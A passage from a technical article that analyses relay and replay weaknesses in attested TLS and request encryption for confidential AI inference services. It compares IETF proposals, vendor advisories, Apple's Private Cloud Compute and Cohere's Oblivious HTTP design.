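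With a changed scope, the formula is 1.08 × (impact + exploitability), rounded up to the next tenth. With an unchanged scope, the factor of 1.08 disappears and the other two values are slightly lower. The entry in CVEFeed contains a second assessment from April 2026 that differs from the first only in its scope:

| Assessment | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official record: changed scope, high complexity | 5.76 | 1.15 | 7.5 (high) |
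| April assessment: unchanged scope, high complexity | 5.18 | 1.05 | 6.3 (medium) |
| Hypothetical: changed scope, low complexity | 5.76 | 2.01 | 8.4 (high) |

A single judgement about scope therefore changes the vulnerability's severity rating from "high" to "medium". Either choice is defensible because the weakness is in Cocos AI's handshake, but the victim is a client on another computer.

The hypothetical row shows how little the precondition affects the score. If the attack needed no special effort, the score would be 8.4. Having to extract a key from a TEE while a client waits counts as "high complexity", which lowers the score by only 0.9. The formula applies the same reduction to an attack that needs only some preparation or lucky timing.

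For this reason the researchers' comparisons with other vulnerabilities are misleading. They note in their draft that Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, also scores 7.5. Anyone on the internet could use Heartbleed to read a vulnerable server's memory without an account, a stolen key or special equipment. Heartbleed scores no higher because the formula counts only its effect on confidentiality, whereas the relay also lets the attacker alter data.

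The draft also compares the 7.5 rating with those of attacks on TEE hardware, which are 5.9 or lower, and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But an attacker may first need a hardware attack to steal the signing key. Two such attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, have no score, so a flaw that depends on one of them can look more serious than the attack itself.

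CVSS base scores don't estimate how likely an attack is. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added a separate assessment to the record the day after publication. CISA listed no known exploitation and judged that attackers couldn't automate the attack, but rated the potential technical impact as total. This assessment describes the hospital's risk better than a single score does. An ordinary criminal on the hospital's network couldn't carry out this relay, but a cloud operator with physical access to the server, or a supplier with a copy of the signing key, might be able to read everything the hospital sends.

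## Repairs to attested TLS: exporters, attestation after the handshake and the dispute at the IETF

The repairs proposed for the relay attack add to the evidence a value that is different for every connection. They differ in how much of the connection that value covers: the Diffie-Hellman secret (level 1), the client's handshake traffic key (level 2) or the application traffic key that encrypts the prompt (level 3).

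### A binder in the handshake signature message

The researchers who reported the relay in Cocos AI proposed tying the evidence to ClientHello and ServerHello by adding a value called a binder to CertificateVerify, the server's signature message.

The small Diffie-Hellman numbers used earlier show why this helps, even if the attacker has stolen the session signing key:

1. The client sends the number 8 in its ClientHello. The attacker intercepts it and answers with 21.
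2. The attacker forwards the client's 8 to the TEE, which answers with 17.
3. The TEE ties its evidence to the opening messages it has seen, which contain 8 and 17.
4. The client's record contains 8 and 21, so the evidence doesn't match and the client disconnects.

Forwarding the 17 unchanged would make the records match, but the attacker then couldn't compute the shared secret.

This repair reaches level 2 because the handshake traffic key depends on the Diffie-Hellman secret and the same two messages. Like every design that attests during the handshake, it can't reach level 3.

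The repair also conflicts with the charter of SEAT, the IETF working group on attested sessions, because the charter forbids changes to existing TLS messages. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) argues that attestation inside the handshake can't be made secure for confidential computing without such changes.

### Cocos AI's exporter

Cocos AI took a different route in version 0.9.0. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe a design that uses a TLS exporter, the function that derives a value unique to one connection:

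1. The client and the agent complete an ordinary TLS 1.3 handshake.
2. The client sends a nonce over the encrypted connection.
3. The agent feeds the nonce into the exporter and hashes the result together with its public key.
4. The agent asks the processor for evidence with this hash in the report data, and sends the evidence to the client.
5. The client computes the same hash from its own side of the connection and compares the two.

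In symbols,

report data = Hash(public key ∥ TLS-Exporter("Attestation", nonce))

In the relay with a stolen signing key, the client and the attacker share the secret 18, and the attacker and the agent share 10. The two connections therefore have different exporter values. The agent's evidence contains a hash computed from the second connection, but the client expects one computed from the first.

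The exporter value is unique to the connection even without the nonce, but the nonce helps when the client asks for evidence a second time on the same connection. A new nonce produces a new exporter value, so the agent can't send the old evidence again. The redesign also stopped using the server-name field to carry the nonce and dropped older versions of TLS for attested connections.

Oina and Miladinovic claim level 2 for their design and call it state of the art for attestation inside the handshake. Their diagram, however, shows the handshake finishing before the client asks for evidence. TLS derives the exporter secret from the same messages as the application traffic keys, up to the server's Finished message, so a design that follows the diagram should reach level 3, which is stronger than they claim.

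### Exported authenticators

Cocos AI based its redesign on *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to the SEAT group. Either side of an existing TLS connection can prove an identity by sending an exported authenticator, which consists of three messages: a certificate, a signature by the matching private key and a checksum. The IETF standard for exported authenticators, published in 2022, does not include attestation. The proposal adds a field for attestation evidence to the certificate message.

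When a model server attests to a client, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The two sides complete a normal TLS handshake, and the client checks the server's hostname certificate.
2. The client sends an authenticator request with a new context value and an empty attestation field, which signals that it wants evidence.
3. The server's TEE computes a 32-byte exporter value from the context value.
4. The TEE hashes its public key together with the exporter value and puts the result in the evidence. The evidence also contains a separate hash of the public key.
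5. The server returns the authenticator with the evidence inside.
6. The client verifies the signature and checksum, recomputes the hash, and checks the evidence against its policy or sends it to a verifier.

This design aims for level 3, for the same reason as Cocos AI's. It also keeps the ordinary certificate check, which the protocols vulnerable to diversion had dropped, and forbids clients from accepting attestation evidence in place of a valid certificate.

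The July 2026 version gives the exporter's label as "Attestation" in one passage and "Attestation Binding" in another. Two programs that followed different passages would compute different values and safely refuse to connect. The standard for exported authenticators does not specify how the request and the answer travel between the two programs, so every application protocol needs its own method. The IETF group lists a companion draft on this subject.

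Like the other bindings, an exporter value gives no protection if an attacker can make the TEE sign report data of the attacker's choice. Sardar and colleagues therefore require that only approved code can trigger evidence generation, and that the measurements cover the code that handles TLS and attestation.

### The gap before the check

A TLS connection is ready for use as soon as the handshake ends, and an ordinary program will start sending data at once. With attestation after the handshake, the client hasn't checked the TEE by then.

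Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems, the company behind Contrast, measured how long the hardware takes. In his preliminary test, which Sardar reproduces, a client connecting to an Intel TDX machine received evidence after a median of 1,020 milliseconds, including the TLS handshake. Verification took another 340. Contrast attested inside the handshake, but the hardware has to do much the same work in either design. If the handshake alone takes 10 milliseconds, the timing after the handshake would look roughly like this:

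| Time | Event | Can the program send data? | Has the client checked the TEE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Client starts to connect | No | No |
| 10 ms | Handshake ends | Yes | No |
| 1,020 ms | Evidence arrives | Yes | No |
| 1,360 ms | Verification succeeds | Yes | Yes |

For about 1.35 seconds, the client could send a prompt to a server it has not checked. If an attacker with a stolen hostname key is at the other end, they can read that prompt before the client rejects the evidence.

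The client can close the gap by withholding the prompt until attestation succeeds. In the exported-authenticator draft, Sardar and colleagues require attestation to finish before either side sends application data to the attested party. To enforce this, Yaroslav Rosomakho, who co-chairs the SEAT group but wrote as an individual, suggested what Sardar quotes as an "explicit shim or gating layer" between the TLS library and the application. The application passes its prompt to this layer, which stores it until verification succeeds and discards it if verification fails. TLSLatch, by Gu and colleagues, already works in a similar way.

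The gate also has to cover shortcuts in TLS. After a handshake, a server can give the client a ticket for resuming the session later without a new certificate check. With 0-RTT, the client can also send data along with its first message. Suppose the client receives a ticket at 10 milliseconds, and another part of the program uses it to open a second connection at 200 milliseconds. The TLS library does not track the attestation still under way on the first connection, so it sends the prompt on the second. The July version of the draft forbids both features on these connections, so every new connection needs a full handshake. If a server sends a ticket anyway, the client has to discard it.

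### The case for attesting inside the handshake

A rival proposal avoids the gap by keeping the evidence in the handshake. Reddy, Yaron Sheffer, Ionuț Mihalcea, Yogesh Deshpande and Thomas Fossati argue that their design lets each side know the other's identity and security state "as soon as the handshake completes". If the evidence fails, the client's TLS library aborts the connection before the client sends the prompt, so application developers don't have to build this check themselves. Reddy and co-authors add that application code tends to be less secure than widely shared components such as TLS libraries.

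This is a strong argument. Oak Session's binding check, for example, could succeed without verifying anything. If each developer wrote their own gate, there would be many more chances for such a mistake. The argument is somewhat weaker if the gate is a shared library, as Rosomakho's suggestion allows.

In January 2026, Rescorla wrote in *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter* that the proposal "plainly violates" the group's charter because it added a new handshake message and extended the TLS key schedule. He gave no opinion on its security, but wrote that the group had to restrict itself to extensions and exporters. *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125*, by Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues, reports that by March they had moved the evidence into an extension of the certificate message and separated their binder from the key schedule.

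In the August version, the server's binder has two steps:

base = HKDF(zeros, "attestation base", Hash(ClientHello ∥ ServerHello))

binder = HKDF(base, "attestation", Hash(server's public key))

The formula starts from a string of zeros, so it neither uses nor changes any TLS secret. This seems to answer the charter objection, but Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that the binder does not prevent relay because it contains no shared secret. Anyone who can see the two opening messages and knows the public key can calculate the binder.

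Reddy and co-authors reply that the binder needs to be unique, not secret, and that neither side can dictate its value. They conclude that their binder and an exporter value offer "equal relay resistance".

The defenders seem to be right on this point, at least for the relay described earlier. The attacker can calculate the binder for their connection with the client, which covers 8 and 21. But they need the hardware's signature on it, and a TEE that computes its own binder will sign only one that covers 8 and 17. If the attacker can make the TEE sign any value they choose, the exporter fails as well, because the attacker is one end of the client's connection and knows its exporter value.

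The danger is greater in what the defenders call split deployments, where the TLS software runs outside the TEE and only the private key stays inside. A compromised host can give the TEE any binder. The draft requires the TEE to check that the binder matches a key it holds, but this doesn't help if the attacker has stolen that key. An exporter value computed outside the TEE would be no safer.

Neither side has published a proof that settles the dispute. Reddy and the co-authors accept that their design still needs formal validation. In a message to another IETF mailing list, Nathanael Ritz, who has proposed a third protocol to the group, reported working on a separate analysis of the same draft.

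The defenders also question the relay attacks' assumption that the session signing key has leaked. In the chat recorded in the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* minutes from March, Mihalcea asked "why only look at the case where priv_EK is leaked", using the researchers' name for that key. A leak might expose some other key instead. Sardar answered that this was the case in which they had found the attack. Rudy pointed out that secure protocols can survive the loss of a private key, citing the Diffie-Hellman exchange as an example. Mihalcea's question is a fair criticism of the severity scores, but it does not justify preferring a weaker binding when a stronger one adds little overhead.

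### How much a round trip is worth

Attestation inside the handshake also saves a round trip (one message to the server and one back). Rudy doubted that this matters when generating the evidence takes far longer than the round trip. Rosomakho objected that this depends on the distance to the server.

Rudy's figures allow a rough comparison. For AMD SEV-SNP, evidence arrived after 140 milliseconds, and he expected verification to take about as long as on Intel, or 340. Suppose the client is on another continent and a round trip takes 150 milliseconds:

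| Server | Without the extra round trip | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | 480 ms | 630 ms | 31% |
| Intel TDX | 1,360 ms | 1,510 ms | 11% |

The extra delay would be negligible between neighbouring machines, where Rudy measured less than 2 milliseconds for a TCP handshake. Rosomakho's point therefore holds for distant AMD servers and short sessions. A delay of 150 milliseconds at the start of a long session matters little to a phone user who waits several seconds for a model's answer.

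Verification inside the handshake often involves requests to other servers, and Rudy found that the delay affected "all sorts of timeouts". Operators also struggled to find out why a connection had failed, because TLS error messages contain very little information. But Rosomakho warned that a pause after the connection opens can disrupt live audio or video more than a slow handshake does. Sardar expects the gate to solve this, because the application would not treat the connection as open until the check had passed.

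### The case for attesting after the handshake

The critics' main technical argument is that evidence sent in the handshake can't reach level 3. Sardar and colleagues describe the core problem in their slides as binding evidence to a server that has not yet authenticated itself. In other slides, they call attestation inside the handshake unsuitable for standardisation and recommend the exported-authenticator draft instead.

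Muhammad Usama Sardar, the leading critic, is also the first author of that draft, so he has an interest in which proposal wins. But Sheffer, Fossati, Mihalcea and Reddy co-wrote both proposals, and Deshpande is the only author of the handshake draft who didn't work on the other one. An appendix to the exported-authenticator draft describes an older handshake proposal as open to diversion and relay, and several people who wrote that proposal put their names to the appendix. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the IETF should standardise attestation during the handshake as well as after it.

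Repeated attestation is the critics' best reason for answering no. If a user talks to an AI agent for six hours and someone changes the server's software after the first hour, the original evidence won't show the change. With exported authenticators, the client can request new evidence with a new exporter value at any time over the same connection.

The handshake draft does not yet resolve this. TLS 1.3 lets a server ask a client to authenticate again later, but it has no equivalent for servers, and in an AI service the server is the side that attests. Reddy and co-authors list three options: putting evidence into a planned extension for renewing keys, putting it into another for updating certificates, or having the client open a new connection. They describe the last as a workaround until the group decides. The client could open the new connection before closing the old one, so the user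 wouldn't notice a break. Sardar counts one round trip for repeated attestation and one and a half for reconnecting.

A service that needs repeated attestation would therefore have to support a method that works after the handshake, and could also use it for the first check. Michael Richardson, discussing small devices in another IETF group, warned against having one protocol for joining a network and another for normal operation. The joining protocol would run only once per device and "would have bugs that never get fixed". But this argument is weak for a phone that sends one question and disconnects.

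Two of the critics' other points are weaker. Sardar argues that evidence sent in the handshake can't cover things that change at run time, such as the weights of a trained model. That is true of weights loaded during the session, but a server that loads its model before any client connects could measure the weights then. Sardar also objects that any client can read the server's evidence before authenticating, and might learn that the firmware is out of date. If attestation happens after the handshake, the server can require the client to authenticate before it sends the evidence. This helps a private service, such as a hospital's, more than one open to anonymous clients.

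Attestation after the handshake also has an unsolved problem. Jonathan Hoyland, who has analysed exported authenticators formally, told the March meeting that successive authenticators aren't tied to each other. A client that requests attestation twice knows that each answer comes from a TEE connected with the session, but not that both come from the same one. An operator might let the first machine answer, then alter it and have a clean machine answer the second request, if the clean machine can access the session's exporter values. Sardar replied that run-time measurements should rule this out. A client could also require the same attested key and chip identifier in both answers, though this would make it harder to move sessions between machines.

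In March, Sardar and colleagues wrote that they knew of no attacks on attestation after the handshake. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their formal analysis was still unfinished in July. Ritz had independently checked the exported-authenticator draft by March, and Sardar thanked him for this at the meeting. Both drafts also contain nearly the same warning that the protocol shows only that the TEE knows the identity key. The platform has to ensure that the key originated in the TEE and has not leaked.

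### Withdrawals and advisories, July to September 2026

The dispute continued after the older handshake draft was withdrawn and the consortium's reference program was archived, both in July 2026. Work on the newer draft also continued, and the argument about relay resistance was added in August.

Further security advisories followed in August and September. Sardar and colleagues list them by title, date and score in their critique, all under the heading of attestation inside the handshake. The titles suggest that the flaws were of different kinds:

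| Date | Product | Flaw | Score | Probable type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August | Cocos AI on Intel TDX | The client can match evidence to the wrong session | 9.1 | Coding error |
| 16 August | Cocos AI on AMD SEV-SNP | The client can accept evidence whose report data is empty or missing | 9.1 | Coding error |
| 24 August | Contrast | Generated policies do not detect every substituted program image | 9.0–10.0 | Coding error, unrelated to TLS |
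| 3 September | Five Privasys components | Evidence has no tie to the TLS session | 7.4 each | Protocol fault |
| 6 September | Privasys client library | Diversion to another machine | 7.4 | Protocol fault |
| 6 September | Privasys client library | The machine can change between the check and its use | 6.3 | Protocol fault |

The AMD flaw in Cocos AI is the clearest coding error. A client that accepts empty report data has no binding, whatever formula it uses, and a client that received its evidence after the handshake could make the same mistake. The Intel flaw is harder to classify. According to its title, it is in the code that verifies Intel evidence, and a protocol fault would probably have affected AMD machines too. Both titles call the software "intra-handshake", which could mean the old design or version 0.9.0, since the company uses that term for both.

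The Contrast flaw is in a different step, where Contrast generates a policy listing which container images, or packaged programs, may run in the TEE. If the policy fails to catch a substituted image, the client can have a correctly bound session with the wrong program. Rudy found the flaw, and Songbo Bu and Sardar found it independently. Sending the evidence after the handshake would not fix the flaw, so its critical score has no bearing on when to attest.

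The critics' table of published vulnerabilities has 14 entries but covers fewer separate faults. Three entries describe the original Cocos AI relay, as listed in the vendor's advisory, the international catalogue and the European one. Five more describe what appears to be the same fault in five Privasys components. The evidence against the old binding is still substantial, because three vendors independently acknowledged the relay.

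On 4 September, Privasys archived in-handshake attestation in two of its TLS libraries and switched to attestation after the handshake. This should fix the missing tie to the session. Fixing the last flaw in the table takes more than this change, because the result of a single check after the handshake also goes out of date. According to the critics' September analysis, Contrast and Meta's Private Processing were the remaining vulnerable implementations.

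The IETF has not chosen among the proposed repairs. At the March meeting, Sheffer asked the group to adopt the handshake draft as an official working document. In a poll there, 7 participants said they had read the latest version and 19 said they had not. The chairs decided that the group would first adopt a document on use cases, then compare the proposals with it. By late September, the group had adopted only the use-case document. New versions of the handshake draft and the exported-authenticator draft appeared on 20 and 19 September, but both were still proposals by individuals. Developers who need a repair now have to build on a draft that may change.

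### Releasing secrets only after attestation

Anjuna, the confidential-computing vendor that defended the hardware after the relay became public, recommends a third order, called attest-then-provision, and sells a product built on it. Before any application session exists, a service verifies each TEE's evidence and gives a shared secret to the TEEs that pass. The TEEs use this secret to authenticate each other and open a private channel. A relay without the secret can't complete the connection.

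The method suits groups of servers whose members are known in advance, such as the machines behind an AI service. The binding problem remains, because the secret has to reach the right TEE. If the service sends the secret over an attested session with a weak binding, an attacker can relay that session and obtain it. The service could instead encrypt the secret to a public key named in the evidence, so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

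Anjuna also claims that diversion becomes impossible because an impostor machine with identical software "could not attest". But the diversion attacks showed that a stranger's genuine TEE can attest too, so the service also needs a list of permitted machines. If a shared secret leaks from one TEE, the thief can impersonate every machine in the group until the operator replaces the secret, whereas a leaked exporter value is useless outside its own connection.

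## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: encrypting each request to an attested key

Most repairs to attested TLS tie evidence to a connection. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, instead has no attested handshake between device and server. The device obtains a server's evidence and public key in advance, then encrypts the whole request to that key, so an attacker in the middle has no session to take over. However, the server's key becomes more valuable to a thief, and the server needs another way to detect repeated requests.

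### How a device prepares a request

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 overview of the design, explains how a device chooses and checks servers. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, filled in the client's side by reverse engineering Apple's software. They found that summarising an email uses PCC, while proofreading a text runs on the device, and that the user isn't told which is happening. For a summary, the steps are roughly these:

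1. The phone proves to an identity service that it may use PCC and receives a long-lived token. It exchanges this for a batch of one-time tokens. Blind signatures keep both kinds of token from revealing the user's identity.
2. Apple's load balancer gives the phone a small set of servers, called nodes, that are probably free.
3. The phone checks each node's certificate and compares the measurements in its evidence with a public log of approved software.
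4. The phone encrypts the email and the long-lived token so that only the nodes that passed can read them. It attaches a one-time token outside this encryption.
5. A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address and forwards the request. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token and passes the request to a node.
6. The node decrypts the email, returns a summary and deletes the data.

The original nodes use Apple's own chips. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, then checks them again in the data centre. It certifies keys rooted in the node's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, only after these checks. An attacker's own machine has no such certificate, so the diversion attacks described earlier would need a key from Apple's fleet.

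The log is append-only, so Apple can't quietly remove a release after using it. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a log entry, so a phone may send data to a server running a release that outsiders can't yet examine. Dittmar and colleagues note that researchers can't rebuild the programs from source code and have to study the compiled versions.

*OpenPcc* (2026), an academic design for a similar service, criticizes Apple for both running the nodes and vouching for their hardware. Apple has since changed this for part of the service. In June 2026, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. At least two independent vendors now have to vouch for the software wherever a compromised component could leak user data. Apple also keeps an append-only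 ledger of the Google hardware in the fleet. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

### Hybrid public-key encryption in three steps

Hybrid public-key encryption (HPKE) is the standard method for encrypting to a public key in a single message. It is called "hybrid" because a public-key method produces a secret, which a faster, ordinary cipher then uses to encrypt the data.

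With the small numbers from the first Diffie-Hellman example, the node's private exponent is 7, and its evidence includes the matching public number, 17.

1. The phone picks a new exponent, 6, and computes its public number for this request, 8.
2. The phone raises 17 to the power 6 and gets the shared secret, 12.
3. The phone derives an encryption key from 12, seals the request with it, sends the result together with the 8, and deletes the 6.

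The node raises 8 to the power 7, also gets 12, and opens the message. In symbols,

key = HKDF(12, 8 ∥ 17 ∥ context)

message = 8 ∥ Encrypt(key, header, request)

The context is information that both sides already have, such as the protocol's name. The header travels unencrypted, but decryption fails if anyone changes it.

The arithmetic is the same as in an interactive exchange, but the phone can finish it alone because it already has the public key, 17. Anyone else can also encrypt to that key, so this form of HPKE does not identify the sender, and PCC relies on its tokens to block unauthorized requests.

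In its overview, Apple describes encrypting a "payload key" to several nodes but doesn't name the algorithm. The phone would encrypt the request once with a random payload key, then encrypt that key separately for each node. With common HPKE algorithms, each encrypted key takes about 80 bytes, so a 1 MB request for five nodes would grow by about 400 bytes. Sending five full copies instead of one would add 4 MB.

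Encrypting each request to only a few nodes also limits the damage if an attacker compromises one. Suppose PCC had 1,000 nodes and each request were encrypted to a random five. One compromised node could decrypt 0.5% of requests, if the attacker could send it copies of them. A user who sent 200 requests would still have a 63% chance of having at least one exposed. Apple's narrower aim is to prevent an attacker from choosing whose requests are exposed. This depends partly on the relay, as *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out, because relay operators who colluded with Apple could identify a user and steer that user's requests to a compromised node.

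### Handshake weaknesses that disappear and those that remain

| Weakness | When the client encrypts each request to an attested key |
|---|---|
| Relay | Fails unless the attacker has the node's decryption key |
| Diversion | Still works with any key that the client accepts |
| Incomplete transcript | Mostly disappears, but unencrypted fields need authentication |
| Downgrade | No negotiation to edit, but an attacker may choose which evidence the client receives |
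| Messages accepted too early | Disappears for single requests, but can return with long-lived connections |
| Memory exhaustion | Remains |
| Outdated evidence | Remains, because the client sends no nonce to the node |
| Replayed requests | New |
| Recorded requests readable after a key theft | New |

The relay attack on Cocos AI worked because a client could accept genuine evidence and still share its secret with someone else. In PCC, anyone may forward a node's evidence, and the load balancer does so routinely. An attacker who forwards it unchanged can't decrypt the request, because the phone encrypts it to the attested key, 17. If the attacker replaces 17 with another key, the evidence no longer verifies.

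Downgrades are harder to rule out. The phone doesn't send a list of options, so an attacker can't force a weaker choice by deleting the stronger ones. But an attacker who controls the load balancer could offer the phone only nodes that run an old, flawed release, if the log still contains one. To prevent this, the phone would have to refuse that release, through an expiry date or a minimum version.

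An unencrypted version number needs the same protection here as in a handshake transcript. HPKE protects the number if it is part of the header or the context. Chromium's *Aggregation service payload encryption details* describes an example from advertising measurement, in which the browser includes the version, a report number and a scheduled time in the authenticated data. Decryption fails unless the receiver supplies exactly the same bytes. Oblivious HTTP likewise feeds the identifiers of the key and its algorithms into the key derivation.

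Both ends still need memory limits, as with Oak Session, although the gateway can check the token before it stores a large request.

### Replayed requests

An attacker who copies an encrypted request can't read it but can send it again. The node would run the model a second time and, if the design protects answers properly, encrypt a result that only the original phone can read. If the request was for an email summary, the replay only wastes computing time. If it asked an agent to book a hotel, the agent might book it twice. In a normal TLS 1.3 handshake, the server contributes a new random value, so an old recording doesn't match the new keys, but a one-message design has no such value.

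PCC's one-time tokens should help, because the gateway can refuse a token it has already seen. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, describe each token as used up after one successful check. But when Dittmar and colleagues restored a used token from a backup, they could use it two to five times before it stopped working. They restarted the computer to rule out an open session as the cause.

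The direct test is stronger evidence than the description. One possible explanation is that several gateways keep separate lists of used tokens and take time to share them. But the researchers attached the old token to new requests, so they did not establish whether a node would process the same encrypted message twice. According to Dittmar and colleagues, Apple acknowledged their reports and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or its checks.

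A node can also detect replayed requests by checking each request's date and keeping a record of recent requests. The IETF's *Oblivious HTTP* (2024) includes this use of dates against replay. A hypothetical node might reject any request more than ten minutes old and store a 32-byte hash of every newer one. At ten requests per second, it would have to keep 6,000 hashes, or 192 KB. The date must be in the encrypted request or the authenticated header, because otherwise an attacker could update it.

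Replay is harder to prevent when a request goes to several nodes. If five nodes can decrypt the same message and each records only its own traffic, an attacker can replay the message once to each node. To prevent this, the nodes would need a shared record of received messages, or the phone would have to specify which one node may process the request.

Message order matters more as PCC takes on longer tasks. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded a new table of contents for Apple's security guide that lists an agent with a persistent connection and limited memory between requests. Unlike a single sealed request, such a connection needs numbered messages and rules about their order.

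### Server keys and forward secrecy

TLS 1.3 has forward secrecy because both sides delete their exponents after the handshake, so a stolen session signing key doesn't decrypt old recordings. With HPKE, the phone deletes its exponent, 6, but the node keeps its own, 7, to decrypt other requests. An attacker can record the phone's public value, 8, and the encrypted email today, steal the 7 next week, compute the shared secret, 12, and read the email.

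Apple's main defence is to hold the decryption keys in the Secure Enclave, which it says makes them impossible to copy or extract. But attackers who controlled the node's software while a key was still in use might be able to pass recorded requests to the Secure Enclave for decryption. The keys therefore still need to expire, and it would also help if the Secure Enclave refused to decrypt the same request twice.

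On Google Cloud, Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine, isolated from outside input, so a malicious request that exploits a bug in the model server doesn't immediately give an attacker access to the keys. The protection depends on which operations the model server can request from the key machine.

Changing keys more often reduces the number of requests that one stolen key can expose. If a node receives ten requests per second, a key that lasts 24 hours protects 864,000 requests, compared with 36,000 for a key that lasts an hour. Each new key requires new attestation evidence, but the node can prepare it in advance so that users don't have to wait. Clients have to discard old evidence promptly, or they will encrypt requests that no node can decrypt.

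| Design | Where the private key is | When the key ends |
|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC | Secure Enclave, or a separate confidential virtual machine on Google Cloud | The 2024 overview gives no period |
| Cohere | Confidential virtual machine | Regular rotation |
| Google Cloud's reference design | Container in a confidential virtual machine | When the container stops |
| OpenPcc | Confidential virtual machine | When the node stops |

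The Google Cloud entry comes from *Confidential AI model serving*, the company's example design for developers. If that design's containers or OpenPcc's nodes run for months, a single theft could expose months of recorded requests. For Apple's protocol, the table of contents recorded by ConductAtlas lists a chapter on attested request handling and an appendix on how devices validate evidence.

### Tying the answer to the request

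Suppose two people ask PCC about their medical test results at the same moment, and a dishonest gateway swaps the answers. Each phone needs a way to detect that it has received the answer to the other person's question.

Oblivious HTTP prevents swapped answers by deriving the answer's key from the secret used for the request, a different label and a new random value from the server. A phone can't open an answer encrypted under another phone's secret, so it rejects a swapped one. Successful decryption also shows that the sender could open the request, but only after the phone has sent its prompt.

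If the answer's key were derived only from the payload key, which all the selected nodes share, the phone could verify that one of those nodes had answered, but not which one. Apple's 2024 overview describes how requests are encrypted, but not how the answer's key is derived.

### Cohere's use of Oblivious HTTP

Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, also encrypts request bodies to an attested key. Its servers combine a protected processor with a graphics chip in confidential mode. At startup, the platform measures the graphics chip's state, the firmware, the kernel, the settings and the workload. Each virtual machine generates its own Oblivious HTTP key pair, and Cohere says that the private keys never leave the protected machines.

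WhatsApp uses Oblivious HTTP to reach a gateway outside the TEE, and then needs an attested TLS session into the TEE. In Cohere's design, the Oblivious HTTP encryption ends inside the TEE, so it hides the prompt and replaces the attested handshake. Clients still have to get the key from verified evidence. The IETF standard assumes that a client already knows the gateway's public key, its identifier and its algorithms, and attestation is one way to check that the key is the right one.

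The two companies also differ in whom the client has to trust. Cohere's evidence depends on keys built into commercial processors and graphics chips, so Cohere doesn't vouch for its own hardware, whereas Apple vouches for its original nodes. But Cohere checks measurements against an approved policy, so the client has to trust whoever writes that policy. Apple commits to a public log, which at least lets outsiders see which releases a device might accept.

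### Published flaws and audits

Researchers have found several weaknesses around PCC's request encryption without breaking the encryption. Zhou and colleagues copied one-time and long-lived tokens from one Mac and used them on another, so that the attacker's requests counted against the victim's daily limit. The one-time tokens lasted about 12 hours and the long-lived ones at least several days, and the victim could not cancel them. The attacker could not read the victim's prompts. Apple released a fix in macOS 26.2.

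The theft worked because nothing tied a token to the device it was issued to. Apple's documentation said that nodes verify that a one-time token came from the accompanying long-lived token, but PCC still answered when Dittmar and colleagues mixed tokens from two Macs. It also accepted a long-lived token after they had replaced its signature with zeros. Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason in Apple's published code: a failed check stops the request only if a setting is turned on, and that setting is off by default. An attacker would still need a valid one-time token, so this weakens Apple's control over abuse more than users' privacy.

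A flaw in the nodes was potentially more serious. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records that an attacker in a privileged network position could obtain sensitive information because of a file-path handling error, which Apple fixed in PCC release 5E290.3. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the attacker could write files with full administrator rights while a node was starting and redirect operating data to an outside server. The researcher, Drinor Selmanaj, received $150,000. ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the leaked data included token counts but no text from prompts or answers.

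Encrypting to an attested key could not have prevented this, because the flaw was in software that Apple had approved and phones would have accepted. The public log does let researchers look for such mistakes, and Apple gives them a virtual research environment that runs nearly unmodified node software on a Mac.

Apple has also published a SOC 3 report (Apple, 2026), a public summary of a formal audit of a company's internal controls, covering May 2025 to April 2026. The audit examined the system that provisions PCC, so it is relevant to whether the right machines receive certificates, but not to replay or the lifetime of request keys.
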